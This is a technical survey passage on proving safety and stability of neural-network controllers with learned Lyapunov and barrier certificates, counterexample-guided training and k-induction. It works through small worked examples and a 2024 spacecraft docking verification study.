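The terms penalise negative values of V, increases in V and a value other than 0 at the equilibrium. A true Lyapunov function gives L = 0, but L = 0 shows only that V has no such violations at the sampled states. Chang and colleagues therefore passed each candidate to dReal, a solver for non-linear formulas over real numbers, which searches the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. dReal may report a state that satisfies the conditions but is within a small tolerance of violating them, which only adds an unnecessary training point.

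They tested the method on four systems with two to six state variables: an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a ducted fan in hover and a balancing two-link robot. Training took 13 to 180 times as long as the searches for violations. For the pendulum, the Lyapunov conditions held throughout a disc of radius 6, although only a sublevel set inside that disc is certain to be a region of attraction.

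The guarantee is narrower than "provable stability" suggests. The check left out a small ball around the equilibrium, where V and its derivative are too close to 0 for reliable arithmetic, so it shows that runs come close to the equilibrium but not that they converge to it. For the fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Almost all the controllers were linear functions initialized from a standard linear design, so the experiments did not test the kind of network that deep reinforcement learning produces.

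Zhao and colleagues used a neural network for the controller as well. In their running example, a car moves at constant speed and must follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line and about 11 degrees of its direction, and must stay within 5 units and 90 degrees. The controller has five hidden neurons and the barrier function ten. They trained both on a grid of 65,536 states, without simulating any runs, and then gave the result to a solver. The only training signal came from the barrier conditions, so this was not reinforcement learning. The resulting controllers usually respected the safety limits but sometimes performed badly in other ways, such as failing to settle.

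### The counterexample-guided loop

Most of these methods share the scheme that *PolarNet* (2026) describes as a learner and a falsifier working in alternation. One complete cycle has five steps:

1. Choose the form of the certificate, such as a network with two hidden layers, and draw an initial sample of states.
2. Train the certificate, and often the controller with it, until the penalty on the sample is 0 or very small.
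3. Negate the conditions and ask a verifier for a state anywhere in the region that satisfies the negation.
4. If the verifier returns such a state, add it to the sample and go back to step 2.
5. If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", stop. The conditions hold at every state in the region.

The loop is easy to follow by hand on the small system (x, y) → (y, x/2). The candidates are V = |x| + c·|y|, with one adjustable weight c, and V must fall by at least 0.025 at every step outside the goal. The sample starts with the states (1, 1) and (0.5, −1), and c starts at 1. V falls by 0.5 at the first state and by 0.25 at the second, so the penalty is 0. But the verifier finds a counterexample at (0, 1), where V is 1 both before and after the step.

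With (0, 1) in the sample, training has to increase c, and might raise it to 2. All three sampled points then pass, but the verifier returns (1, 0). Its successor is (0, 0.5), and V is again 1 at both points. With (1, 0) added to the sample, training has to lower c, say to 1.5. V now falls by 0.25·|x| + 0.5·|y| at each step. Outside the goal, at least one coordinate exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, so V always falls by more than 0.025. The verifier returns "unsatisfiable" and the loop ends.

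The proof depends only on the verifier's last answer, so training may use any shortcut that produces good candidates. The third barrier condition applies only where B = 0, and a random sample almost never lies exactly on that surface. Peruffo and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to all samples in a narrow belt around it, but training often reduced the penalty by moving the surface to where the belt contained no samples. They solved this by rewarding samples in the belt at which B falls instead of penalising those at which it rises. They also gave a small reward for satisfying the first two conditions by a margin, because the verifier easily refuted candidates that only just passed on the samples.

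The counterexamples made Peruffo and colleagues' loop up to 100 times faster than a method that trained a barrier network once, verified it at the end and restarted on the same data if the check failed. The loop also needed up to 1,000 times fewer samples. However, their verifier tested the weaker condition dB/dt ≤ 0 on the barrier, so in principle it could accept a function that is flat there, like x³ in the example above.

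The loop may also run forever, since a continuous region can always contain another counterexample. A timeout therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) avoids this problem by restricting the candidates to a family that convex optimisation can search. Each counterexample rules out part of the family, and after finitely many rounds the method either finds a Lyapunov function or proves that the family contains none. Methods for general neural certificates have no such guarantee.

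Fossil is a software library that runs the loop for Lyapunov and barrier functions. Edwards and colleagues extended it to more properties, built from the requirements that runs reach one set, avoid another and remain in a third. Their tool can train a controller along with the certificate, but its certificates are for continuous time.

When the loop retrains the controller, the proof applies to the final version. A controller first trained by reinforcement learning may have changed considerably by then, so its earlier test results may no longer describe it.

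### Certificates that nobody has checked everywhere

Many learned certificates are never checked on every state. Their designers only train V on sampled states and find few or no violations. Mandal and colleagues explain that this makes larger systems manageable, and that the number of violations should approach zero as the data grows. But sampling doesn't prove that any particular certificate has no violations.

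Random sampling can miss a violation, as with the first candidate in the example above, V = |x| + |y|. V falls by |x|/2, which is less than 0.025 wherever |x| is below 0.05. The part of this strip outside the goal makes up about 4.5 per cent of the initial square, and fifty random samples all miss it about one time in ten. With more state variables, a violation that is narrow in several directions occupies a much smaller share of the space, so random sampling is far less likely to find it.

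Samples can support a statistical claim. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, for example, describes barrier certificates with an error probability and a confidence level. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every state, but it quantifies how much trust the samples justify.

A function that fits its samples is only a candidate certificate until a verifier has checked it over the whole region, but the terminology can hide this. Dawson and colleagues describe learned certificates in general as data-driven proofs, and their examples include walking robots, precise quadrotor flight and "provably safe" control of more than 1,000 agents. But Mandal and colleagues list neural barrier functions for multi-agent control among the methods that offer no rigorous guarantee.

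### Reaching and avoiding in discrete time

For a controller that acts at discrete steps, a certificate needs no derivative, because its conditions compare V at one state with V at the next. V can therefore be a ReLU network, which verifiers such as Marabou accept. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) transferred the method of Chang and colleagues to this setting for stability. Mandal and colleagues state conditions for the full reach-while-avoid task. A function V is a certificate if there are numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that

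- V(s) ≤ β for every initial state s,
- V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s, and
- V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ε for every state s outside the goal with V(s) ≤ β, where s′ = f(s, π(s)) is the next state.

The three numbers (α, β, ε) are a witness for the certificate. The third condition does not apply to states with V above β, so a certificate can assign values above β to the unreachable states that can make k-induction fail. The sublevel set V ≤ β serves as the invariant.

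To prove that these conditions are sufficient, take a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … from an initial state and suppose that it is outside the goal at steps 0 to t − 1. The first condition gives V(s₀) ≤ β. The third condition then applies to s₀, so V(s₁) ≤ β − ε. This is still below β, so if s₁ is outside the goal, the third condition applies again. Repeating the argument t times gives

V(sₜ) ≤ β − t·ε.

The system stays safe on its way to the goal because every state up to and including the first goal state has V ≤ β, while every unsafe state has V ≥ α > β.

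To show that the run reaches the goal, let min V be the smallest value of V. Since V(sₜ) cannot be smaller than this, min V ≤ β − t·ε, and therefore t ≤ (β − min V)/ε. The run cannot stay outside the goal longer than this, so it arrives within that many steps.

The lower bound on V is needed only to prove that the system reaches the goal. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, the goal is −1, and the unsafe states are those at or below −2. If V(s) = −s, all three conditions hold with β = 0, α = 2 and ε = 1. The counter is safe, but it never reaches the goal because V can keep decreasing forever. A ReLU network has a minimum on any closed and bounded region, and Mandal and colleagues note that the finite range of floating-point numbers also provides a lower bound.

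The conditions allow the next step from a goal state to lead anywhere, even to an unsafe state. The certificate therefore proves safety only until the system first reaches the goal, whereas the reach-while-avoid task, as defined earlier, requires safety for the whole run. This makes no difference if the run ends on arrival, as a docking manoeuvre might. Otherwise the proof needs an additional condition inside the goal, similar to the continuous-time requirement in Edwards and colleagues' work that the system remain in a set.

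Verifiers also usually work on a bounded region, so a proof must rule out runs that leave it. One way is to treat everything outside the region as unsafe and check that no step from a state with V ≤ β leads there.

The third condition requires the largest query, which contains one copy of the controller, one of the dynamics and two of V, however long the runs are. This avoids the growth with k that made unrolling so computationally demanding, but V is a second network to train and include in the verification. The 2024 docking study therefore fixed some of V's values by hand and divided the task among several certificates.

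### A certificate for the small system

The function from the loop, V = |x| + 1.5·|y|, is a complete reach-while-avoid certificate for the small system. Its witness is α = 3, β = 2.5 and ε = 0.025:

- Initial states have |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, so V is at most 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.
- Unsafe states have |x| ≥ 3, so V is at least 3.
- The next state is (y, x/2), where V equals |y| + 0.75·|x|. The fall is therefore 0.25·|x| + 0.5·|y|, which exceeds 0.025 outside the goal.

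No run from the initial set can pass through the state (0, 4), whose successor is unsafe, because V is 6 there, far above β. In this system V also does not rise inside the goal, so runs stay safe after reaching it. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), V is a small network with four ReLUs. The query for the third condition has ten ReLUs, four in each copy of V and two in the controller, compared with 16 in the eight-step unrolling.

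The minimum of V is 0, so the proof guarantees arrival within 2.5/0.025 = 100 steps. The run from (1, 1) takes 8 steps. The bound is loose because ε can be no larger than the smallest decrease in V, which occurs just outside the goal. On the first step from (1, 1), V falls from 2.5 to 1.75, a decrease of 30ε. Changing the weight helps only a little, since the best value for this family, c = 4/3, still gives a bound of 70 steps.

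Measuring the decrease as a fraction of V gives a much better bound with the same function. From every state, one step reduces V to at most 0.75 times its previous value, so after 12 steps V is at most 2.5 × 0.75¹², or about 0.08. Any state with V ≤ 0.1 is in the goal, so the system must reach the goal within 12 steps.

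## The spacecraft docking study of 2024: proving progress by k-induction

In 2024, researchers from Stanford University, GE Aerospace Research, the US Air Force and several other institutions tried k-induction and certificates on the same problem, in which a learned controller steers one spacecraft to another. Mandal and colleagues presented the k-induction results at an avionics conference in San Diego that September and the certificate results in a separate paper. With k-induction, they proved a form of progress throughout a large region, meaning that after a few steps the spacecraft is either nearer to its target or slower, but they did not prove that it docks.

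### The docking benchmark

The task comes from a set of test environments for aerospace control that Ravaioli and colleagues published in 2022. A "deputy" spacecraft has to approach a "chief", which stays at the origin of a two-dimensional coordinate system. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) in metres and its velocity (ẋ, ẏ) in metres per second. The controller outputs two thrust forces, Fx and Fy, each between −1 and 1 newton. JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking*, an example model for software that computes reachable states, uses the same state variables and constants.

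Mandal and colleagues describe the motion with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how one craft moves relative to another in orbit:

ẍ = 2n·ẏ + 3n²·x + Fx/m

ÿ = −2n·ẋ + Fy/m

Here ẍ and ÿ are accelerations, and m is the deputy's mass, 12 kilograms. The constant n is the angular speed of the orbit, 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes.

Close to the chief, the thrusters affect the deputy's motion far more than orbital effects do. Full thrust in one direction gives an acceleration of 1/12, or about 0.083, metres per second squared. At 25 metres from the chief and a speed of 0.2 metres per second, the terms with n contribute at most about 0.0005 metres per second squared. Without thrust, the deputy therefore keeps an almost constant velocity. The controller can directly change the deputy's velocity but not its position, so a deputy that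 is drifting away keeps drifting until it has braked.

The controller acts at discrete steps of length T, so verification requires a formula for the state T seconds later. The differential equations have an exact solution for constant thrust, but the version printed in both papers has mistakes. The position should not change when T = 0, but the printed formula for x adds 2Fy/(mn), about 162 metres at full thrust, because this term lacks a factor of T. The group's plotted simulations show no such jumps, so the mistakes are probably only in the printed formulas.

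The original benchmark counts the deputy as docked when it is within 0.5 metres of the chief. It also sets a speed limit that depends on the distance:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²)

The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the chief, 0.25 at a distance of 25 metres and 0.51 at 150 metres. A state that exceeds the limit is unsafe.

### Replacing curves with straight lines

Marabou, the verifier the group used, handles linear constraints, ReLUs, absolute values and maxima. It cannot directly handle the docking circle or the square roots in the speed limit.

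Mandal and colleagues replaced the circular docking region with a square with sides of 0.7 metres. Its corners are 0.495 metres from the centre, just inside the circle, so a deputy that reaches the square has also reached the original docking region. The liveness condition requires |x| ≤ 0.35 and |y| ≤ 0.35 at some step. It restricts only position, so a deputy that flies straight through the square also satisfies it.

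For the speed limit they used the fact that the length of a vector equals its largest projection onto any direction. If we try only N evenly spaced directions, the largest projection may fall slightly short of the true length, but never below cos(π/N) times that length. This gives a lower and an upper bound:

under(a, b) = maxᵢ (|a|·cos θᵢ + |b|·sin θᵢ)

over(a, b) = under(a, b) / cos(π/N)

Because of the absolute values, the angles θᵢ only need to cover 0 to 90 degrees. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. With N = 8, the angles are 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the projections are 3, 4.95 and 4. The lower bound is therefore 4.95, and the upper bound is 4.95/cos(22.5°), or 5.36. The group used N = 400, for which the two bounds differ by only about 0.003 per cent.

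The encoded version then treats a state as unsafe if

over(ẋ, ẏ) > 0.2 + 2n·under(x, y).

This overestimates the speed and underestimates the distance, so it also underestimates the limit. Every state that breaks the real limit also breaks the encoded one, as do a few borderline states that are actually safe. A proof that the deputy never breaks the encoded limit therefore holds for the real limit too.

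The k-induction experiments concerned only liveness. In the appendix of the certificate paper, Mandal and colleagues describe a separate query for the speed limit, which amounts to k-induction with k = 1. The deputy starts within the limit, so it is enough to show that no single step leads from a state within the limit to one that exceeds it. The query is again conservative, since it includes every state that might be within the limit before the step and every state that might exceed it afterwards. A result of "unsatisfiable" would prove safety wherever the check applies, but they do not report the result.

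### Redesigning the controller for verification

The group first tried to verify a controller with the benchmark's original architecture. The queries took a long time, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. They then changed the network and its training to make verification easier, an approach they call "design for verification". They kept the original reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation.

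| | Original benchmark | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | two, with 256 tanh units each | two, with 20 ReLUs each |
| Starting radius in training | 150 m | 5 m |
| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Inputs to the network | position, velocity, speed, current speed limit | position, velocity |
| Distance used in the reward | Euclidean | Manhattan |

The smaller network affects the queries most directly. Unrolling the redesigned controller for 12 steps produces 480 ReLUs, whereas the original would produce 6,144 tanh units, which few verifiers accept.

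A smaller controller was not necessarily worse at docking. For the certificate paper, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with the benchmark's algorithm and simulated 4,000 runs with each. In every run the spacecraft started at rest, at a position within ±10 metres in x and y. A network with two layers of 16 neurons docked every time and took 50 steps on average, compared with 51 for two layers of 200. Two layers of eight also docked every time but needed 389 steps, and with two layers of four only 10 per cent of the runs succeeded.

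How often the controller stayed within the speed limit showed no clear relation to its size. It did so in 30 per cent of runs with two layers of 16 neurons, 5 per cent with two layers of 32, and 100 per cent with two layers of 64. The simulations also show why the group did not simply unroll the whole manoeuvre. It took 50 steps on average, so unrolling it would require 50 copies of the 40-ReLU controller, or 2,000 ReLUs, and longer runs would require more.

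Mandal and colleagues removed two inputs, the deputy's speed and its current speed limit. Both are non-linear functions of the state, so they would have complicated every query. The researchers also suspected that these inputs led the network to learn irregular paths. The controller can still learn to respect the limit, because both quantities can be calculated from the position and velocity. The smaller docking radius in training, 0.25 metres, makes each run end further inside the goal, so that behaviour at the edge of the goal does not depend on how runs end.

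The new distance reward uses the Manhattan distance d = |x| + |y|, which needs only absolute values. The reward at step t is

2·(e^(−a₁·dₜ) − e^(−a₁·dₜ₋₁)) + 2·(e^(−a₂·dₜ) − e^(−a₂·dₜ₋₁)),

with a₁ = ln(2)/5 and a₂ = ln(2)/0.5. The first exponential halves with every 5 metres of distance and the second with every half metre. Moving from 5 metres to 4.5 metres therefore earns about 0.07, while moving from 1 metre to 0.5 metres earns about 0.62. The second term gives the controller a strong reason to finish the approach instead of circling nearby. The rewards for docking, for limiting the use of thrust and for staying within the speed limit remained as before.

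### The property that they proved

The distance to the chief, the obvious ranking function for docking, does not fall at every step. A deputy moving away at 0.2 metres per second needs 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop, and it moves another 24 centimetres away in that time.

In principle a larger k solves this problem. Suppose that the deputy moves along a straight line through the chief, and that after stopping it accelerates back with full thrust until it reaches 0.2 metres per second. It passes its starting point 4.8 seconds after it began to brake, and after six seconds it is 24 centimetres closer than at the start. The trained controller did not always turn back so promptly, so Mandal and colleagues chose a weaker property. Let D = |x| + |y| be the Manhattan distance and S = |ẋ| + |ẏ| the corresponding measure of speed. The property is that, for some ε > 0,

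Dₖ < D₀ − ε or Sₖ < S₀ − ε,

where D₀ and S₀ are the values in any state and Dₖ and Sₖ the values k steps later. A deputy that moves away from the chief satisfies the property as long as it is slowing down.

They prove that if this holds from every state, with a k that may depend on the state, the distance must fall at some step. If it never did, the first alternative would never apply, so the speed S would have to keep falling by more than ε, which is impossible because S cannot be negative.

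The query is more like one for a ranking function than one for ordinary k-induction for safety. It unrolls the controller and the dynamics for k steps from an arbitrary state, and it is satisfiable if there is a run in which neither D nor S falls by more than ε. It makes no assumption about the states in between and needs no base case. The group started with k = 1 and increased k until the query was unsatisfiable, up to a maximum of 20.

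### Results for 71 subregions

The proof covers positions with x and y between −25 and 25 metres, and velocities between −0.2 and 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Mandal and colleagues first divided the positions into 25 subregions, then further divided any subregion on which the verifier ran out of time. Each value of k had a time limit of about 1.4 hours.

They ended up with 71 subregions, and the verifier proved the property in every one.

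| | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Run time in seconds | 0.02 | 1.76 | 193.62 | 4,295.86 |

The successful runs took about 3.8 hours in total, not counting attempts that timed out. The five-step proof for Aurora took longer than that, although Aurora's network is only slightly larger. Dividing the state space probably accounts for much of the difference, because many ReLUs are always active or always inactive within a small subregion.

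The subregions near the goal were the hardest and needed the most subdivision, while some distant ones needed none. One would expect this from the geometry. A small change in position makes little difference to the best direction of thrust far from the chief but can reverse it nearby, so more ReLUs remain undecided there.

The training runs started only 5 metres from the chief, so most of the region lies well outside the area where the controller was trained. Simulations from random states were also consistent with the proof. The result does not cover the original starting distance of 150 metres, and the group described scaling back up to larger distances as ongoing work.

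The property is stronger for actual docking runs because, according to the certificate paper, the deputy spacecraft always starts at rest. Its speed cannot fall below zero, so wherever the proof applies, the deputy must be more than ε closer to the chief after at most 12 steps. It is then moving, and the proof again allows a fall in speed instead of a fall in distance.

### Where the counterexamples were

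One counterexample for the original controller starts at x = 0.53 and y = 0.51, almost at rest and just outside the docking region. The deputy moves steadily away from the chief and turns back only after many steps. From the same state, the redesigned controller flies it almost directly towards the goal. The original run shows that the deputy can move away for longer than the k-step queries could cover, but it doesn't show that the original controller fails to dock, since the deputy eventually turns back.

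Mandal and colleagues report other counterexamples in the certificate paper, where they looked for properties that would imply docking, such as a falling distance to the goal, and that might hold for small k. The counterexamples typically lay in a cone around one of the axes, where only one position coordinate is close to zero. The group explains that the spacecraft needs elaborate manoeuvres to reach the goal from there.

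The Manhattan distance may also contribute to the difficulty near the axes. At (5, 0), drifting either way along y increases D, even if the Euclidean distance barely changes, so a small sideways movement can cancel the deputy's progress along x. At (5, 3), by contrast, drifting in the negative y-direction reduces D. The published counterexample for the original controller lies almost on the diagonal between the axes, so it has a different cause.

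In the certificate paper, the group concludes that these common counterexamples limit the practicality of k-induction. This is consistent with the 71 successful proofs, which were of a weaker property. The verifier refuted the certificate paper's properties, which were strong enough to imply docking. The property it proved in the 71 cases allows a fall in speed instead, so it does not imply docking.

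### States at rest and runs that leave the region

The property as printed cannot hold throughout the region. If the deputy is at rest at the origin, D and S are both zero, and neither can fall. The same is true of every state in which both are at most ε. These states lie inside the stated bounds and violate the property for every k, yet the verifier reported no violation in any subregion.

Mandal and colleagues must therefore have excluded some states, but they do not say which. The natural choice would be to exclude the docking square, because a deputy there has already arrived. Outside the square, D is greater than 0.35, so a deputy at rest can still satisfy the property by moving closer. The random simulations would not have revealed the problem, because a random state almost never has both a distance and a speed below ε if ε is small.

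The argument that the distance must eventually fall applies the property at one state, then at a later one, and so on, so all these states must be inside the verified region. Another difficulty is that some runs leave this region whatever the controller does. A deputy at x = 25 moving outwards at 0.2 metres per second drifts about 24 centimetres beyond the edge even under full braking. The queries also do not prevent the controller from accelerating beyond 0.2 metres per second in one direction.

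Enforcing the speed limit would not solve this, because the limit and the region do not match. At 25 metres from the chief, the limit allows 0.25 metres per second along one axis, which is outside the verified range. The region also contains states with a velocity of 0.2 metres per second in both directions. Their total speed is 0.28 metres per second, which exceeds the limit at every position in the region.

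Runs that start at rest well inside the region may never come near its edges, but proving this would require finding an invariant within the region, as in the earlier examples of k-induction. Without one, the 71 results prove what happens over the next k steps from each state covered but do not combine into a statement about whole runs.

### Why progress does not prove arrival

Even if every run stayed in the region, the deputy might not arrive. The distance has to fall repeatedly, but nothing limits how much it rises in between. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge this and formulate a second property, under which a deputy that starts to approach must eventually get closer by a minimum amount. Formally, if the distance falls in the first step (D₁ < D₀), then Dₖ < D₀ − ε for some k. They left the proof to future work.

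As written, the two properties together would still not guarantee arrival. Suppose that ε = 0.5, and consider only the pair (D, S) of distance and speed. A run could then repeat the cycle

(1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), …

From (1, 2) the speed falls by 1 in the next step, which satisfies the first property. The distance rises, so the second property does not apply. From (2, 1) the distance falls by 1, which satisfies both properties. The cycle can repeat forever without the distance dropping below 1.

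This logical possibility does not show that the real spacecraft could behave this way, because the pairs leave out the dynamics, which determine how distance and speed can change together. However, a body in ordinary physical motion can satisfy the first property without ever arriving. If it follows an elliptical path around the chief, pulled inwards as if by a spring, it slows down on its way out and speeds up on its way in. At every point, either its speed or its distance will fall substantially within half a circuit. The second property would exclude this path because, just before the closest approach, the distance is still falling but has less than ε left to fall.

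The second property fails to rule out the artificial cycle only because the cycle's distance changes by more than ε in a single step. If ε were larger than any one-step change in distance, the two properties would prove arrival for runs that stay in the region. Suppose such a run never docks. By the first property, its distance falls at some step. Let L be the greatest lower bound of the distance from then on. We can find a downward step that ends as close to L as we like. Because one step changes the distance by less than ε, we can choose one that begins less than ε above L. The second property then requires the distance to fall below L later in the run, which is impossible.

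The group gives neither the value of ε nor the length of a time step, so it is unclear whether this condition could hold here. The condition also needs an exception for runs that dock first, since a deputy just outside the square may have little distance left to cover.

A more direct solution would be a single quantity that combines distance and speed and always falls. One candidate is D + c·S, where c is a fixed number of seconds. With c = 2, a deputy that brakes from 0.2 metres per second while moving directly away adds 0.24 to D but takes 0.4 off 2S, so the total falls. If such a quantity were a ranking function, and runs stayed in the region, the deputy would have to arrive. It could not cycle, because the quantity would have to return to its earlier value. The difficulty is finding a combination that works for the trained controller from every state, including those near the axes.

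### Approaches that did not work

Before they settled on the Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues tried polar coordinates, which describe the position by its distance r from the chief and an angle θ. The Euclidean distance is then simply one of the state variables, and the property becomes

r′ − r < −ε or ṙ′ − ṙ < −ε,

where ṙ is the rate at which the distance changes and the dashes mark values k steps later. They succeeded in training a controller with polar inputs, after adjusting the learning rate, the order of the inputs and their scaling.

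Polar coordinates simplified the property but made the dynamics much harder to encode, and the attempt failed as a result. The group found no closed-form solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations in polar coordinates, so they converted the rectangular formulas using sines, cosines, square roots and an inverse tangent. This was good enough for simulation, but the verifier needs piecewise linear expressions. The group tried to produce these with OVERT, a tool that approximates non-linear functions, but the results were too complex to use.

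They also tried following whole sets of states instead of using a ranking function. The forward method starts with the set of initial states, constructs a second set containing every state reachable from it in k steps, and repeats this from each new set. If one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal, every run has reached the goal. In the small system from the earlier sections, for example, the initial square has shrunk into the goal by step 8.

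For the spacecraft, the group could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. Each set needs a shape simple enough for the verifier, and a simple shape usually includes states that no run reaches. A box, for example, combines every position in it with every velocity, even if the deputy is slow only in one part of the box and fast only in another. The next set must also cover the successors of these extra states, so the sets can grow faster than the controller makes the real runs converge.

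The backward method starts from the goal and looks for a set of states that all enter the goal within k steps. It then looks for a set of states that all enter that set, and repeats this until the sets include the initial states. The difficulty in this study was finding a large enough set at each stage. If each set adds only a narrow margin to the one before, working back to the initial states takes many stages.

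### Cycles that no spacecraft follows

Grid reachability divides the state space into cells, which become the nodes of a graph. An arrow connects cell A to cell B if the verifier finds a state in A from which the deputy reaches B in k steps. If the arrows outside the goal form no cycle and none leaves the grid, every run must eventually reach the goal, because a run that stayed outside it would run out of new cells.

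Mandal and colleagues applied this with k = 1 to positions within ±10 metres and velocities within ±1.6 metres per second. A slow deputy can stay in the same cell for many steps, so they first had to deal with arrows from a cell to itself. In a cell where one component of the velocity always has the same sign, the deputy keeps moving in one direction and must eventually leave, so they could ignore the arrow. They made the cells around zero velocity very narrow, so that the deputy leaves them within k steps. They also made the cells large enough that one step could only reach a neighbouring cell, which reduced the number of queries.

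Longer cycles remained, and dividing the cells further produced more of them, because an arrow from one cell to another requires only one state in the first that leads to the second. Suppose one state in cell A leads to cell B, and a different state in B leads back to A. The graph then contains a cycle between A and B, but the run that enters B from A may never pass through the state that leads back.

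The group published a spurious path of nine cells. It begins almost at rest, about 4 to 5 metres from the chief in both x and y. For the first three cells it moves towards the goal. Between the third and fourth cells, the y-velocity changes from negative to positive. The path then drifts outwards until it reaches a cell that extends beyond y = 10, the edge of the grid.

This path is unrealistic. Each cell is about 1.56 metres wide, and for most of the way out the deputy's velocity in the y-direction is below 0.09 metres per second, so it would need at least 17 seconds to cross a cell. Yet the path moves to a new cell at almost every step. This is possible because the graph records only which cell the deputy is in, so after entering a cell at one side, the deputy may continue from any state in the cell, including one at the opposite side.

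Every cell had a path leading out of the grid. Some of the exits near the edges were real, because the grid included velocities far above the speed limit. A deputy moving at 1.6 metres per second needs about 15 metres to stop under full braking, which is more than the distance from the centre of the grid to its edge. A narrower range of velocities would have removed these exits, but not the spurious cycles.

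In the certificate paper, Mandal and colleagues report that cycles appeared even with small cells and even when the controller reached the goal. They attribute this to velocities close to zero, where the controller's behaviour is hard to predict, especially near the docking region. They thought further refinement might eventually make the grid workable, but judged it too complex and used certificates instead. A certificate assigns a value to each state rather than each cell, so it does not introduce these spurious jumps within a cell.

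## The spacecraft docking study of 2024: filtered and compositional certificates

In Prague in October 2024, Mandal and colleagues presented their certificates for the docking spacecraft. Each certificate had to meet the reach-while-avoid conditions for starting positions within ±a metres of the chief in both x and y, with a between 1 and 11. As before, the deputy started at rest and the goal was the docking square. Any position more than a + 1 metres from the chief in x or y was unsafe. Certificates trained in the ordinary way almost never passed verification, even for a = 1. The group therefore set some of the certificate's values by hand and, for larger regions, divided the task among several controllers.

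### Setting values by hand

Goal and unsafe states often have simple descriptions, such as |x| ≤ 0.35 and |y| ≤ 0.35, so a short program can recognise them without a neural network. A filtered certificate takes advantage of this. Let N be the neural network, and choose constants c₁ ≤ β and c₂ ≥ α. The certificate is then

- V(s) = c₁ if s is a goal state,
- V(s) = c₂ if s is an unsafe state,
- V(s) = N(s) for every other state.

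The group used β = 1, α = 1.00001, c₁ = −10 and c₂ = 1.2.

Every unsafe state now has a value above α by definition, so the network does not have to learn this condition and the verifier does not have to check it. Assigning goal states a value of −10 makes the decrease condition easier to learn. A newly initialised network may give some goal states values above β. A step into one of them would count as an increase in V even though the deputy has just docked, and training would have to correct this. With the assigned value, the same step counts as a large decrease.

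The small system from the earlier sections, (x, y) → (y, x/2), shows how the filter for unsafe states helps. Suppose positions with |x| ≥ 2.2 are unsafe, instead of |x| ≥ 3. The function V = |x| + 1.5·|y| is then no longer a certificate, because β must be at least 2.5 to cover the initial states, but the unsafe state (2.3, 0) has a value of only 2.3. If we set V to 3 on all unsafe states, we only have to rule out a step from a state with V ≤ 2.5 to an unsafe one. The next position is y, and 1.5·|y| ≤ 2.5 implies |y| is at most 1.67, which is below 2.2, so there is no such step and the modified function is a valid certificate.

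### Training the network

With the filters in place, training needs samples only from the initial set and from states that are neither goal nor unsafe states. If s′ is the successor of s, the two loss terms are

L₁ = c_s · mean of ReLU(δ₁ + V(s) − β), over the sampled initial states,

L₂ = c_d · mean of ReLU(δ₂ + ε + V(s′) − V(s)), taken over the sampled states that are outside the goal and unsafe sets and satisfy V(s) ≤ β.

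L₁ penalises values of V that are too high at initial states, and L₂ penalises steps on which V falls too little. The weights are c_s = 1 and c_d = 10, because the decrease condition is much harder to satisfy. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ make training stricter than verification. The required decrease is ε = 10⁻⁷, but δ₂ + ε is 10⁻⁴, so L₂ reaches zero only when V falls by at least a thousand times the required amount at every sampled state covered by the term.

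L₂ ignores states with V above β, so training can reduce it by raising V above β almost everywhere. L₁ prevents this only if the sample contains enough initial states. In the docking task, initial states all have velocity exactly zero, so a random sample of positions and velocities would contain almost none of them. Mandal and colleagues warn of this problem for chains of certificates. Their remedy is to pick states from the region each new certificate must cover and add random neighbours of those states.

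The counterexample-guided loop starts with a controller trained by reinforcement learning and adjusts it together with the certificate, using Marabou as the verifier. For each counterexample, the group added several nearby points to the training data so that the networks would learn smooth behaviour there instead of fitting a single point. They also reduced the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 after the first round. A trial ended when Marabou found no more violations or after 12 hours.

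### The altered query

Marabou checks the network N without the filters, and N can take any value on goal and unsafe states. The group therefore rewrote the decrease condition. For every state s that is neither a goal state nor unsafe and has N(s) ≤ β, the verifier now has to prove that

- s′ is not an unsafe state, and
- either s′ is a goal state or N(s) − N(s′) ≥ ε.

The original condition also rules out steps to unsafe states, because such steps would raise V from at most 1 to 1.2. The new condition is weaker only for steps into the goal, where it requires no decrease. For example, if N(s) were −12, a step into the goal would raise V to −10, which only the new condition allows.

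The earlier proof still works with N in place of V. The verifier separately checks that N ≤ β at every initial state. If a state is safe, outside the goal, and has N ≤ β, the altered condition ensures that the next state is safe, and N falls by at least ε unless the next state is in the goal. N has a minimum on a bounded region, so a run can take at most (β − min N)/ε steps outside the goal before the next step enters it.

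The query is small, with 160 ReLUs from two copies of the certificate network (two layers of 30 ReLUs each) and one copy of the 40-ReLU controller, plus a few that limit the thrust to the permitted range. For a fixed step length, the sines and cosines in the solution of the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are constants, so the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust. This lets Marabou handle the dynamics without approximating them.

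### Why the networks are small

The group compared controller sizes, as described in the previous section, before it first used the counterexample-guided loop. The table gives the full results for runs of up to 2,000 steps.

| Hidden layers | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
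| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

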